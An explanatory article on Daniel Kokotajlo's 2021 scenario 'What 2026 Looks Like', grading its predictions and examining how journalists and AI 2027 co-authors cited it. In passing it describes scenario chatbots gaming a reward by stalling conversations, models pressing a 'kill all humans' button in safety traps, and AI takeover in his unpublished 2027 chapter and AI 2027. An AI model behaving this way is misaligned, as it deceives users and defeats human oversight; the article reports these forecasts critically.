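# How "What 2026 Looks Like" built Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting reputation in the press

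## What the 2021 post was and what it predicted

In *What 2026 looks like*, a blog post published on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo told a year-by-year story of how artificial intelligence would develop from 2022 to 2026. The post became his main credential as a forecaster in April 2025, when he and four co-authors released a second scenario, AI 2027. Scott Alexander, one of those co-authors, wrote "He got it all right" in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, then listed some exceptions. The journalist Kevin Roose judged that a number of the predictions had "proved prescient", a line now included in the encyclopedia entry *Daniel Kokotajlo (researcher)*.

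In August 2021 Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a nonprofit that studies worst-case outcomes of advanced AI. He joined OpenAI in 2022. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by his present organisation, the AI Futures Project, gives both "early 2022" and "late 2022" for the move. The best-known language model in August 2021 was OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It continued text that a user typed, often fluently but often with mistakes. As the LessWrong user Thane (2025) pointed out, Kokotajlo was writing "before ChatGPT, before even the Instruct models", which OpenAI trained to follow instructions.

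### Writing the future one year at a time

Kokotajlo wrote the post for an online workshop that he and Katja Grace organised for the research group AI Impacts on 25 and 26 June 2021. Their invitation, *Vignettes Workshop (AI Impacts)*, asked people to write plausible future histories of the world, criticise the implausible parts of one another's ("Wouldn't the US government do something at that point?"), then revise and repeat. They called the results vignettes, meaning short, concrete stories of one possible future, written as realistically as possible. The exercise was meant to check abstract views about the future of AI. AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) says that any such view, whether hopeful or predicting extinction, ought to have some plausible concrete version.

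Kokotajlo wrote a history of 2022, treated it as though it had happened, wrote the 2023 that seemed most plausible after it, and continued year by year. He argued that most storytellers start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, whereas real events unfold from past to future and aren't arranged to prove a point. He also wanted dates and numbers, which he found lacking in the AI disaster stories then in circulation.

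The more detail a story like this includes, the less likely all of it is to come true. If each of the five yearly chapters had a 50 percent chance of being right given the chapters before it, the chance of all five being right would be 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. An early mistake also affects later chapters, because each chapter takes the earlier ones as given. Kokotajlo wrote, "I fully expect the actual world to diverge quickly", and admitted that at numerous points he had put down something he found implausible because he could think of nothing better.

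He then challenged anyone who later held the divergence against his judgment to produce their own vignette from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. If they could, he wrote, "I bow deeply in respect!" The demand is fair in that vague forecasts are hard to prove wrong, but it is also convenient for him, because few people wrote five-year AI stories in 2021 and so few critics could meet it. Readers can still check the claims one by one, as several people later did.

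Kokotajlo used two kinds of reasoning in the story, the first of which was extrapolation. Developers had been making their models much larger, and he extended the trend, as he told Collier (2026) in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. For his cost projections he drew on the work of Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, who had estimated when training a transformative AI system would become affordable. Her estimate depended on the price of computation, how much computation a given ability requires (less each year, as algorithms improve), and how much companies are willing to spend. Kokotajlo thought he was projecting prices to fall and algorithms to improve about 50 percent faster than she expected in the near term, and spending to grow a bit less. In his story, by 2025 computation costs a tenth of what it did in 2020 and training a giant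 model takes a tenth as much of it, so a training run that would have cost a billion dollars in 2020 costs ten million.

Kokotajlo arrived at the rest of his predictions by asking what a developer could obviously do next with a machine that predicts text. A developer could train it to converse, or let it write notes to itself on the way to an answer. The next step was to have many calls to the model feed into one another, with one part of the system delegating work and another checking it. Kokotajlo called such a system a "bureaucracy"; developers now speak of agent frameworks or scaffolds. In his example, a user tells an assistant "Buy me a USB stick", and the assistant hands the job to a "smart buyer" component, which searches, compares prices and makes the purchase.

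### The five years

In the story, GPT-3 is obsolete in 2022. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models of about the same size trained on text, images and video, and have tuned them to answer questions or chat. The chatbots are fun but erratic. Intellectuals find them shallow, but people pay for them. Developers build the first bureaucracies, which are not very useful yet.

Kokotajlo predicted that by 2023 the biggest models would have about half a trillion parameters, and that training one would take a year, hundreds of millions of dollars and a significant fraction of Nvidia's chip output. The parameter count was more cautious than it looks, because GPT-3 had been more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, and Kokotajlo allowed for only a threefold increase in the three years after it, with further growth "looking hard". Revenue would cover the training costs within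 a year or so. The hype would be "insane", and venture capital would pour into startups, but most of their apps wouldn't work. Self-driving cars and drone delivery would still seem a long way off. Almost half of the people who worry about AI risk would think that some point of no return would probably come by 2030.

The ceiling on size shapes the next two chapters. In 2024 the hype fades and companies refine the models they have, while the largest training run stays at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations). That is about 160 times the roughly 3 × 10^23 used to train GPT-3. China and the United States fight over chips with export controls and tariffs, while new factories begin to relieve the chip shortage. Models can now produce a "stream of consciousness" in text, but they get distracted and drift into gibberish. Their failures are obvious rather than cleverly deceptive. For example,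 when engineers reward a chatbot for long conversations, it stalls to keep people talking.

In the post's version of 2025, it is fashionable to run models for longer, inside cleverer bureaucracies, before they answer. Kokotajlo wrote that models are "trillions of parameters big already", which seems inconsistent with his figures of half a trillion in 2023 and nothing substantially bigger in 2024. He did not explain the jump. The year's milestone is that AI matches human experts at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and break alliances. Developers achieve this by putting a large pretrained model inside a bureaucracy and training the whole system by reinforcement learning (trial and reward). Safety researchers set traps to see whether models will do something treacherous, and some models press a "kill all humans" button. Hardly anyone is shocked, because models in other set-ups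 refuse to press the button or say that Islam is true, and a determined researcher can find evidence for almost any conclusion.

In the post's account of 2026, "the age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." The technique from Diplomacy produces companions that play video games with their users and assistants that do serious economic work. Hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots, mostly for help with errands and cover letters. The stock market goes "crazy", some workers lose their jobs to automation, a new chip shortage begins, and world GDP grows no faster than before.

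### Propaganda, a divided internet and chatbots with grievances

Later summaries tend to stop around this point. Kokotajlo wrote three paragraphs about assistants, the economy and chips in his 2026 chapter, and the rest of it is about persuasion and what chatbots say about themselves.

The post's predictions about persuasion start in 2024, when Russia and other states use language models to produce far more propaganda for the same money. Political campaigns train models on polling data, rewarding them for measured shifts in the audience towards some opinion rather than for clicks or sales. (Kokotajlo set this in the run-up to "Harris' election", assuming she would win in 2024.) Social networks adjust their recommendations to lower the chance that a user will write something worth censoring in the next 48 hours. Chatbots, which used to change the subject when politics came up, now learn to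 bring people round to "better views". Kokotajlo softened one claim after publication, when Grace objected that most Americans do not get their news from sites like Twitter and Reddit.

Kokotajlo predicted that by 2026 censorship and AI persuasion would have split the internet into four territories, controlled by the Western Left, the Western Right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. This happens partly because the AI systems that censor and persuade are expensive to build, so small firms rent Google's and accept their slant. Dissenters have to build everything themselves. He imagined Mormons creating a "Christian Coalition" with its own email client, social network and payment processor, which are all buggy and years behind. In his scenario, most people stay in one territory and adopt its opinions. Regulation is patchy, Western governments are gridlocked, and people call it a miracle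 that the United States is not yet in a civil war.

The last part of the chapter is about what Kokotajlo called "chatbot class consciousness", borrowing the Marxist term. In the scenario, users ask chatbots about their feelings millions of times a day. The answers contradict one another at first, which is embarrassing, so training pushes each model towards a consistent account of itself. Denying any feelings would be consistent, but users find it boring and hard to believe. At least in the Western Left's territory, the most successful chatbots describe their pains and pleasures, call the status quo unjust and say they hope for a utopia that humans and AIs share. Some companies try to forbid this but settle for making the chatbot first say that the matter is speculative. Nobody in the story can show whether the chatbots actually feel anything. Kokotajlo told Collier that he thought to ask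 the question only once his scenario had led him to it, which he saw as an argument for writing scenarios.

### The chapter he did not publish

Kokotajlo had meant to continue the story until it reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." In a comment under the post, dated to December 2022 by the AI Futures Project, he explained that he stopped because he found AI takeover "difficult and confusing" to write about and wanted to get the earlier years online first. In his unfinished draft for 2027, AI takes over. He expected the singularity, when technology advances beyond what humans can follow, by about 2028 or 2029. He said that when he wrote the story, his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches humans at nearly all intellectual work, was "something like 2029". The median is the year by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

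Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2029, yet he put a takeover in 2027, saying only that the story had led there as he wrote it. The two dates can be consistent, because a median can differ from a mode, the single most likely year. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 15 percent in 2029, and spreads the other half thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. A writer who picks the most plausible next step every year will probably end up closer to the mode, although the copy of the post on the Effective Altruism Forum was labeled "Daniel's median future".

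Kokotajlo wrote this comment sixteen months after the post and did not attach the draft, so readers have only his word for what was in it, but his earlier statements are consistent with his account. In November 2020 he put the chance of a "point of no return" by 2030 at about 50 percent. The AI Futures Project also reports that his median estimate for the arrival of AGI moved from around 2070 in 2018 to 2029 in August 2021. It inferred the 2018 estimate from a forecast he made on the prediction site Metaculus.

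Kokotajlo wanted the ending on the record because he thought people had agreed with the story too easily. In his reply to Thane, he recalled that acquaintances at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him it seemed about right. LessWrong's users later ranked it ninth among the forum's posts of 2021, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. He suspected that many of the people who agreed expected AGI to be twenty or more years away and had not noticed that events like those in his 2026 would be strong evidence against that view. He asked them to name any ability AI would need to speed up AI research, or to take over, that was not already in the story in some weak but fast-growing form. One commenter instead objected to a detail of the singularity, a swarm of solar collectors around the sun, and much of the thread was about whether Mercury could be taken apart for materials without melting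 the machinery. Kokotajlo asked the commenter whether he disagreed with anything about 2026.

By the time of that comment, his median had moved to 2027. He and his collaborators began the first draft of what became AI 2027 in January 2024.

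## How accurate the forecasts were

The only numerical grading of the post so far covers its first three chapters. In *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, Jonny Spicer (2025) picked out 35 predictions for 2022, 2023 and 2024 and gave each two marks. He published the results on 24 February 2025, about five weeks before AI 2027 came out.

Spicer marked each prediction for correctness and difficulty. For correctness, a plainly wrong prediction got 0, an ambiguous case or near miss got 1, and a plainly right one got 2. Difficulty ran from 1 (people generally knew it already) through 3 (speculative, but in line with a trend) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on). He took both scales from the research firm Arb, which had used them to grade futurists, and multiplied the two marks to get a score for "smartness".

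| Chapter | Right | Partly right | Wrong | Total | Fully right | Mean correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 78% | 1.67 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 10 | 50% | 1.40 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 44% | 1.13 |
| All | 19 | 9 | 7 | 35 | 54% | 1.34 |

The yearly counts are Spicer's, and the bottom row is calculated from them. His own totals were 8 partly right and 6 wrong, which with 19 right makes 33 predictions instead of 35. He also reported a mean of 1.43, which is slightly too high. The yearly counts give (2 × 19 + 9) / 35, or 1.34. His figures may come from different drafts, since he changed several scores along the way.

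Spicer spent roughly an hour on the scoring and relied mostly on his intuition. He revised some correctness scores after hearing from Eli Lifland, soon to be a co-author of AI 2027. Lifland did not check every prediction or endorse every score. The only second set of scores came from OpenAI's o3-mini, a language model, which scored the 2022 and 2023 predictions and differed from Spicer by an average of 0.75 points on a 0-to-2 scale. The model had no web search and its training data ended in October 2023, so the gap isn't strong evidence against Spicer's scores.

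It is also hard to judge how good a score of 54 percent is. Spicer could compare it only with Arb's average correctness score for Isaac Asimov, 0.82, and he called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was writing 36 years ahead on average. Nobody has scored another forecaster from 2021 on the same scale. The score gives equal weight to very different predictions, such as "The hype is building" and a figure for the largest training run in the world.

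Two later reviews assess the claims qualitatively. One is Kokotajlo's own, in his interview with Collier for the magazine Asterisk. The interview dates from the first half of 2026, probably early on, since they discuss the constitution Anthropic published that January for its model Claude as fresh news. The other is by Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, posted on 1 December 2026, which draws on both Spicer and the interview and so isn't fully independent. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) scored the newer scenario in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, but nobody seems to have numerically scored the last two chapters of the old one.

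### Models, training runs and revenue

Kokotajlo expected chatbots to catch on in 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November of that year. In a comment under *What 2026 looks like* that December, he said he had felt "mildly bad" about his chatbot-centred story until a month earlier. He also said he had expected the public models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than they were.

Kokotajlo correctly predicted that models would reason by writing notes to themselves, now called a chain of thought, but he was too pessimistic about 2024. In his story, models that do this drift into gibberish that year, and running them for longer pays off only in 2025. OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason this way, in September 2024, and it did well at mathematics and code from the start. The *2025 impact report* (2026) from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, describes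 reasoning models as established during 2025.

The most precise number in the post is the one for the largest training run of 2024, 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Developers rarely publish such figures, so outsiders estimate them from the chips used and the time taken. In *Compute-intensive models*, a table of such estimates, GPT-4 (2023) stands at 2.1 × 10^25 and Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at 4.6 × 10^26. Grok-3 came out in February 2025 and was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above 10^26. The largest model released in 2024 was therefore probably below that line, while Meta gave a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 for its Llama 3.1. Kokotajlo, writing three years ahead, was within about a factor of two. (Spicer had first checked the claim against a much smaller Chinese model, until a commenter pointed him to Grok-2, at 3 × 10^25.)

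Graders disagree about the sentence just before that number, "We don't see anything substantially bigger." Spicer thought it one of the most impressive predictions in the post. Collier told Kokotajlo that developers did train some bigger models in 2024, and Kokotajlo did not dispute this. Whether the prediction was right depends on whether one dates a model by its release or by its training. Google had announced Gemini Ultra, at around 5 × 10^25 FLOP, in December 2023, and no model released in 2024 was clearly much larger. But Grok-3 used about nine times the computation Kokotajlo allowed for, and a model that big released in February 2025 must have been trained largely in 2024. Kokotajlo was right about what the public would see, but his explanation, that companies would be refining old models "rather than training new or bigger ones," was wrong for at least one company.

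His claim that by 2025 bigger models would no longer be "what's cool" has held up better. GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship that year, took less computation to train than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. Developers were instead spending money on experiments with training methods. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it much better than smaller rivals. Epoch AI expects training runs to start growing again.

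In the 2023 chapter, Kokotajlo predicted that the biggest models would have about half a trillion parameters, cost hundreds of millions of dollars and take "a whole year" to train. The size and cost were roughly right. Google's PaLM had already reached 540 billion parameters in April 2022, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. The training time was far off. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* puts the first year-long runs at around 2029 on current trends, with a 90 percent interval from 2026 to 2036.

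Kokotajlo also predicted that by 2023 revenue would repay the cost of training within a year or so. Collier counts this as correct because OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $2 billion at the end of that year. That is right if "training costs" means the final run of one successful model. The prediction looks weaker if the term includes all the computation a developer pays for, and weaker still for developers other than OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on computation and infrastructure in 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, when its revenue was still a fraction of that.

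Even some of the odder details about safety research came close. Collier pointed out that researchers in 2025 did set up situations in which a model could gain from treachery, and that people then argued about what the results meant. Kokotajlo later tried to get ChatGPT to say that Islam is true, as some models do in the story, and mostly succeeded after a lot of coaxing. He had also predicted that in 2025 a popular LessWrong post would turn out to be mostly written by an AI, but neither he nor Collier could recall one.

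### Right events, wrong dates and routes

The United States announced its main controls on chip exports to China in October 2022. Both Collier and Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, count this against Kokotajlo, who mentioned export controls only in his chapter for 2024. This is a little harsh, because he wrote that the two countries were "in a full-on chip battle now" without saying when it had begun, and the United States tightened the controls in 2023 and again in 2024.

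His forecast for Diplomacy was less accurate. Meta's program Cicero reached the top tenth of players in an online league in 2022, three years earlier than he had forecast. Meta also combined a fairly small language model with a separate planning program, whereas Kokotajlo had imagined a giant model at the centre of a system trained as a whole. In his 2022 comment he said that the result had come faster than he expected but "in a less generalizeable way". He also told Collier that Cicero was "kind of cheating", because its opponents didn't know they were playing a machine and might have exploited it if they had.

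The method matters more than the date here, because in the story the useful assistants of 2026 are developed from the Diplomacy system. Kokotajlo expected developers to combine game-playing programs and language models by training language models on games. They did combine the two lines of research, but they trained the models on mathematics, coding and web research. "That was totally wrong," he said of his version. Epoch AI's *Tracking large-scale AI models* is consistent with his admission, since it lists no game-playing system after AlphaGo Zero in 2017.

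Game-playing AI did not become much of a product either. Kokotajlo had imagined a companion that plays with its user and chats about the game, and he now thinks he should have done some calculations first. A model needs a lot of computation to process video, and OpenAI wouldn't earn much more if ChatGPT could play Minecraft. Progress has also been slow by the standards of the field. *Hurtling through 2026* (Cotra, 2026) reports that no Claude model finished Pokémon Red until May 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7 did so in about 112,000 steps. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil said he expects AI to be able to beat any game on the online store Steam in 2027.

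### What did not happen

Spicer thought two claims about 2024 were the furthest off. One was that hype would fade because chatbots had already won most of the users they were going to get. A commenter replied that this seemed "completely on the money". The claim about hype is arguable, since there was a lot of talk that year about disappointing returns. But the claim about users was wrong, as OpenAI reported 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and 300 million in December 2024.

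The other failed forecast was that new factories would ease the chip shortage. Spicer counted seven that opened between 2022 and 2024, of which only three could apparently make chips relevant to AI and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier added that the shortage got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory, and suggested that people with bold AI forecasts tend to underestimate how long physical things take. Kokotajlo accepted the miss but rejected the generalisation, noting that he had also predicted no self-driving cars. That prediction was too pessimistic, as Waymo already sold driverless rides in Phoenix when he wrote it and was giving more than 250,000 paid rides a week by spring 2025. This supports his objection, because the error runs in the opposite direction to the one about chips.

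The post mentioned in passing that Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election, but Donald Trump won. The error matters because the political half of the story relied on the same kind of extrapolation. Kokotajlo told Collier that in 2021 many technology companies seemed openly left-wing and seemed to be using moderation to steer debate. He assumed that they would continue, using AI to make this more effective, and that their opponents would leave and build their own internet. Instead, the practice became "uncool", and some of the companies sided with Trump.

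The predicted division of the internet into ideological territories never happened. When Spicer's grading appeared, Kokotajlo joked that Musk's purchase of Twitter and Trump's launch of Truth Social might mean things were "basically on track", but acknowledged that plenty of leftists still used Twitter. By 2026 he called the prediction a failure. Collier's more fundamental objection is that Kokotajlo expected AI to cause the split, but AI played little part in creating the rival networks that do exist.

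Alexander, Nardo and Kokotajlo himself all count the propaganda forecast as a miss. "I basically missed this," Kokotajlo told Collier, though he then partly retracted it. He said he has "huge error bars" and that the effect might be exactly as large as he predicted without anyone realising, because the people who run bot farms don't publish their results. His point about the evidence is fair, but an effect nobody can observe doesn't count as a success for the forecast, and much of what he described (patchy regulation, an openly divided public) would have been easy to see.

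Collier thinks part of the explanation is technical. Building a chatbot with a political slant has turned out to be hard. xAI has had limited success with Grok, and even Chinese models give much the same answers as Western ones on many contested questions, perhaps because they learn from similar text. Kokotajlo answered that a competent propagandist would tilt a model only slightly, in a way outsiders couldn't detect. He doesn't believe any company is doing this now.

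Nardo concludes that the technical forecasts held up and that most of the political, geopolitical and cultural ones did not. Spicer had the same impression in 2025. Nardo argues that AI forecasters did well by taking straight lines on graphs of computing power seriously, and that politics has no such lines. The pattern is real but has more exceptions than Nardo's lists suggest. The chip war was a good geopolitical forecast, while the industrial forecast of new factories and the technical forecast of training on games, both of which Nardo leaves out, failed.

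### The 2026 chapter in December 2026

"The age of the AI assistant" arrived when "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted it would. Collier and Nardo both count this forecast as correct, and Kokotajlo is pleased with it. His forecast that "hundreds of millions" of people would use chatbots was too low. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September.

Kokotajlo also correctly predicted a chip shortage for 2026, and Epoch AI wrote in November that demand still outstrips supply. But "What 2026 Looks Like" describes a new shortage that comes after factories "thought they had caught up", while the actual shortage is the old one continuing.

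Kokotajlo also wrote that AI would not yet have accelerated world GDP growth. In the interview he says he may have underestimated AI here. But his original claim was only about the world's growth rate, which may not rise even if AI adds to growth in one country. The International Monetary Fund put world growth at a little over 3 percent for 2025, below the average for the two decades before the pandemic. The claim looks right so far, though full figures for 2026 don't exist yet.

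The passage on chatbots' accounts of their own feelings is harder to grade. Nardo lists it among the technical successes because chatbots do talk about their feelings and companies do shape what they say. Kokotajlo calls it "partly right, partly wrong". As he expected, companies began by having chatbots flatly deny having feelings, and some have moved away from this. Anthropic, for example, avoids training Claude to do so. But he had predicted that users' boredom would force the change, and Collier argued that Anthropic and xAI acted out of conviction. Kokotajlo agreed that he had probably put too much weight on the market. The story also has the most successful chatbots denouncing the status quo and calling for a shared utopia, which their real counterparts do not do.

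Kokotajlo most underestimated AI's capacity for original ideas. In the 2025 chapter, models produce mostly "plausible-sounding-garbage" when researchers ask for help with AI safety, and the one good idea on record is probably luck. The 2026 assistants he imagined run errands and provide services but discover nothing. In August 2026 Cotra, whose cost projections he had used for the post, described "dozens of esoteric theorems falling to AI" and reviewed forecasts she had made that had begun to look too conservative within months. In October OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open problem about how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction.

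The interview with Collier took place too early in the year to cover these results. They bear on Kokotajlo's 2022 challenge to name a crucial ability that his story lacked. Having good research ideas is a plausible answer, and his chapter for 2025 came close to ruling it out.

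## How the press used the post, and whether it was fair

National newspapers first wrote about Kokotajlo as a whistleblower. In June 2024 Roose reported in the New York Times that nine current and former OpenAI employees accused the company of recklessness and secrecy, and that Kokotajlo was one of the organisers. He had resigned in April and refused to sign OpenAI's exit paperwork, which barred departing employees from criticising the company. He expected the refusal to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million. Roose did not mention "What 2026 Looks Like" in the article, which the NZ Herald reprinted. Three days later his podcast, Hard Fork, released *A Conversation With Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada* (2024), which included a second interview that the hosts advertised as an account of why Kokotajlo had risked the money.

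TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) followed in September, as part of the magazine's list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Tharin Pillay wrote about the resignation, the equity and an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public about AI. Pillay also reported that Kokotajlo believed AI was fast approaching human-level ability, but did not mention the post or any other past prediction. It would be unreasonable to fault either journalist for this, because they were writing about what he had done at OpenAI, and a three-year-old blog post had little bearing on that.

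### The 2050 forecast

Roose did mention one older forecast in June 2024, but misleadingly. He wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted in his "previous job at an AI safety organisation" that AGI might arrive in 2050, then shortened his timelines after seeing how quickly AI was improving. But by August 2021, while Kokotajlo was still in that job at the Center on Long-Term Risk, his median estimate was already 2029.

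The 2050 figure probably goes back to early 2020, when Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 40 percent chance of arriving by 2040. The AI Futures Project infers a median of about 2050 from that estimate. By November of that year, his median was about 2030. Roose's sentence may be literally true if Kokotajlo held the 2050 view early in that job or in an earlier one. But it reads as though he expected AGI in mid-century until he saw the inside of OpenAI. His median moved by only two years around the time he joined, and he later wrote that "things have gone mostly as I expected." If Roose had cited the 2021 post, readers would have known that Kokotajlo expected rapid progress before he had any inside information.

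### An early mention on a podcast

At least one specialist podcast covered the post before newspapers did. In late 2024, Nathan Labenz interviewed Kokotajlo and the policy writer Dean Ball about their TIME article on transparency at AI companies, in The Cognitive Revolution episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Labenz called the post "prescient and often cited" in his introduction, then asked Kokotajlo what he had got right and wrong. Kokotajlo said his biggest miss was AI-powered censorship and propaganda, where he had fallen for "a classic fallacy" by working out what would be technically possible and assuming that somebody would do it.

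Ball thought the other two were underselling the post. He said Kokotajlo had got the experience of following AI in 2024 "dead right in so many ways", which made his scenarios of catastrophe hard to dismiss. Ball's praise carries some weight because he had criticised California's AI safety bill SB 1047 and thought some of the risks overblown. But he was also promoting a joint proposal with Kokotajlo, and the chapter he singled out is the one Spicer later scored lowest.

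The post was therefore already a credential among people who followed AI closely. General readers met it in April 2025.

### Newspapers and magazines in 2025

When AI 2027 came out, Roose covered it for the New York Times in an article that The Star also ran as *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025). In two sentences on the old post, he wrote that Kokotajlo had written in 2021 about how AI would progress, that "a number of his predictions proved prescient", and that Kokotajlo had become convinced he was good at this kind of forecasting. Roose didn't name any predictions that had come true or failed.

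The claim is accurate and modest. Roose also treated the new scenario, AI 2027, with some skepticism. He called some of the group's views extreme and quoted Ali Farhadi, the head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, who said the forecast didn't seem "grounded in scientific evidence". Roose himself doubted that superhuman coding systems would automatically gain the other skills needed for general intelligence, and he was wary of forecasts that assume smooth exponential progress. But these doubts were all about AI 2027. Nobody in the article questioned the older record, which Roose brought up right after saying that many crazy-seeming predictions about AI had come true. He gave readers the post as a reason for trust, but no way to judge how good a reason it was.

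Kokotajlo's encyclopedia entry later quoted only the first part of Roose's sentence. The full sentence in the newspaper goes on to explain why Kokotajlo thought another scenario was worth writing. The shortened quotation makes a passing remark look like a considered assessment of the post.

In May, Rothman made a larger claim in *Two Paths for A.I.*, an essay for the New Yorker: "Much of what he'd predicted had come to pass before the titular year." This is defensible too, given Spicer's marks, but "before the titular year" makes the post sound a little better than it was. Kokotajlo gave each development a year, so an early arrival, like that of the Diplomacy program, was an error in his forecast. Rothman mentioned no misses alongside the claim. He did contrast Kokotajlo with Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists who expect AI to change the world slowly, so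 readers got a serious opposing view of AI's future, though not of the post's accuracy.

Rothman also came close to repeating the confusion over 2050. He described Kokotajlo's work tracking AI progress at OpenAI, then wrote that "at one point" Kokotajlo had to shift his timelines by decades. The order suggests that this happened at OpenAI, but the big shift came in 2020. In Douthat's *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025), which the New York Times published the same month, Kokotajlo said that GPT-3 persuaded him in 2020 that the technology he feared would probably arrive in his lifetime, and maybe within a decade or so.

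Neither man mentioned the 2021 post in that long interview. Douthat challenged Kokotajlo's argument, objecting that even a superintelligence would need land and supply chains to build robot factories. He predicted this would take five to ten years, while Kokotajlo expected much less. He also asked whether AI systems' habit of making things up might limit them, and whether people would still prefer a human plumber. The interview contains no claim about Kokotajlo's record to correct, and listeners who heard his reasons had less need to rely on his reputation. Still, several of his answers came down to "hard to predict" and "our current guess", so it would have been useful to know how his earlier guesses had turned out.

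### Co-authors and advocates

People connected with AI 2027 made much stronger claims. Alexander told readers of Astral Codex Ten that he had been "doing some writing and publicity work" for the project since October. His statement "He got it all right" is false, but he took it back in the next line and then listed three real misses (chip controls, Diplomacy and propaganda). Although he left out the chip factories and the divided internet, he told his readers more about the failures than Roose or Rothman told theirs.

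Alexander's description of 2021 is less reliable. He wrote that the post came two years before ChatGPT, but the gap was just under sixteen months. He also wrote that in 2021 one could, with great effort, get an AI to add single-digit numbers correctly more than half the time. OpenAI had already reported in 2020 that GPT-3 got two-digit sums right every time after seeing a few examples. Both errors make the starting point look more primitive, and so the forecast more remarkable. Alexander also implied that the post got Kokotajlo his job at OpenAI, writing "I wasn't the only one who noticed" and then saying that the company hired him a year later, but he gave no evidence for the connection.

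Alexander repeated the claim in a launch-day interview with Patel, *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, saying that Kokotajlo had got it "almost exactly right". Kokotajlo, the other guest, objected, saying "I think you're hyping up a little bit too much." He said he had got "a bunch of stuff right, a bunch of stuff wrong". Alexander told listeners to read the post and decide which of them was right. Patel raised many objections to the new scenario but did not ask Kokotajlo what he had got wrong in the earlier post.

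Kokotajlo thought of *AI 2027* as a sequel to the 2021 post and would have liked to call it "What 2027 Looks Like". In a launch note that Manuel copied to the Effective Altruism Forum, he began with the 2021 post, which he called his most popular. At the top of the website, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists "previous forecasting successes" among the things that informed the scenario. In a footnote to that phrase, Kokotajlo and colleagues credit the 2021 post with predicting the rise of chatbots, chain of thought, inference scaling (running models for longer to get better answers), "sweeping AI chip export controls" and $100 million training runs, but they list no failures.

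The list is broadly accurate, though "sweeping" overstates Kokotajlo's brief mention of export controls. Elsewhere on the page, Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that the post "got many things wrong" but give no example. Kokotajlo's biography there says that his predictions have "held up well" and links to Spicer's grading, where readers can find the misses. The biography also links to the TIME profile and to Roose's June 2024 article, which are evidence of his conduct at OpenAI, not of his forecasting.

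In summer 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which encourages people to work on AI risk, made a video about AI 2027, and Luisa Rodriguez played the soundtrack on the charity's podcast. The video's presenter, Aric Floyd, credits Kokotajlo with four predictions, all of which are in the footnote, and "sweeping AI chip export controls" appears there word for word. Floyd mentions no misses and says that Kokotajlo is "known for being very early and very right". Each of the four examples is fair, but Kokotajlo and his co-authors had already picked them out as successes, so they can't support a verdict on his whole record. The video lasts about half an hour, which was long enough to mention a failure or two. It is the least fair of the widely seen accounts, and it may have reached more people than the newspaper articles did, since Rodriguez said that video adaptations of AI 2027 had drawn millions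 of views.

A column from spring 2025 on the Taiwanese archive SayIt is weaker on the facts. Its writer says most of the predictions for 2026 "have since come true", although much of 2025 and all of 2026 still lay ahead. The writer counts as a success a forecast that AI would create "misinformation risks", which is close to the prediction that Kokotajlo calls his biggest miss.

People closer to the project generally made stronger claims about the post. Journalists wrote "a number" and "much", while a co-author wrote "all" and an advocacy group wrote "very right". Kokotajlo was the exception, since he was consistently more modest about the post than his admirers. The claims did not grow steadily as they passed from writer to writer, since the most extravagant appeared on the first day.

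### Coverage in 2026

Careless summaries could also make him look worse. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that he had pushed back his forecasts, and the AI Futures Project published a list of their mistakes. In April 2025 his most likely year for AGI had been 2027 and his median had been 2028. By the following winter his median was the end of 2030. Some reporters compared the 2027 figure with the later median, which made the delay look about a year longer than it was. The business magazine Inc. ran the headline "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". In the scenario Kokotajlo wrote with colleagues, AI wipes out humanity in mid-2030, and only in one of the two endings.

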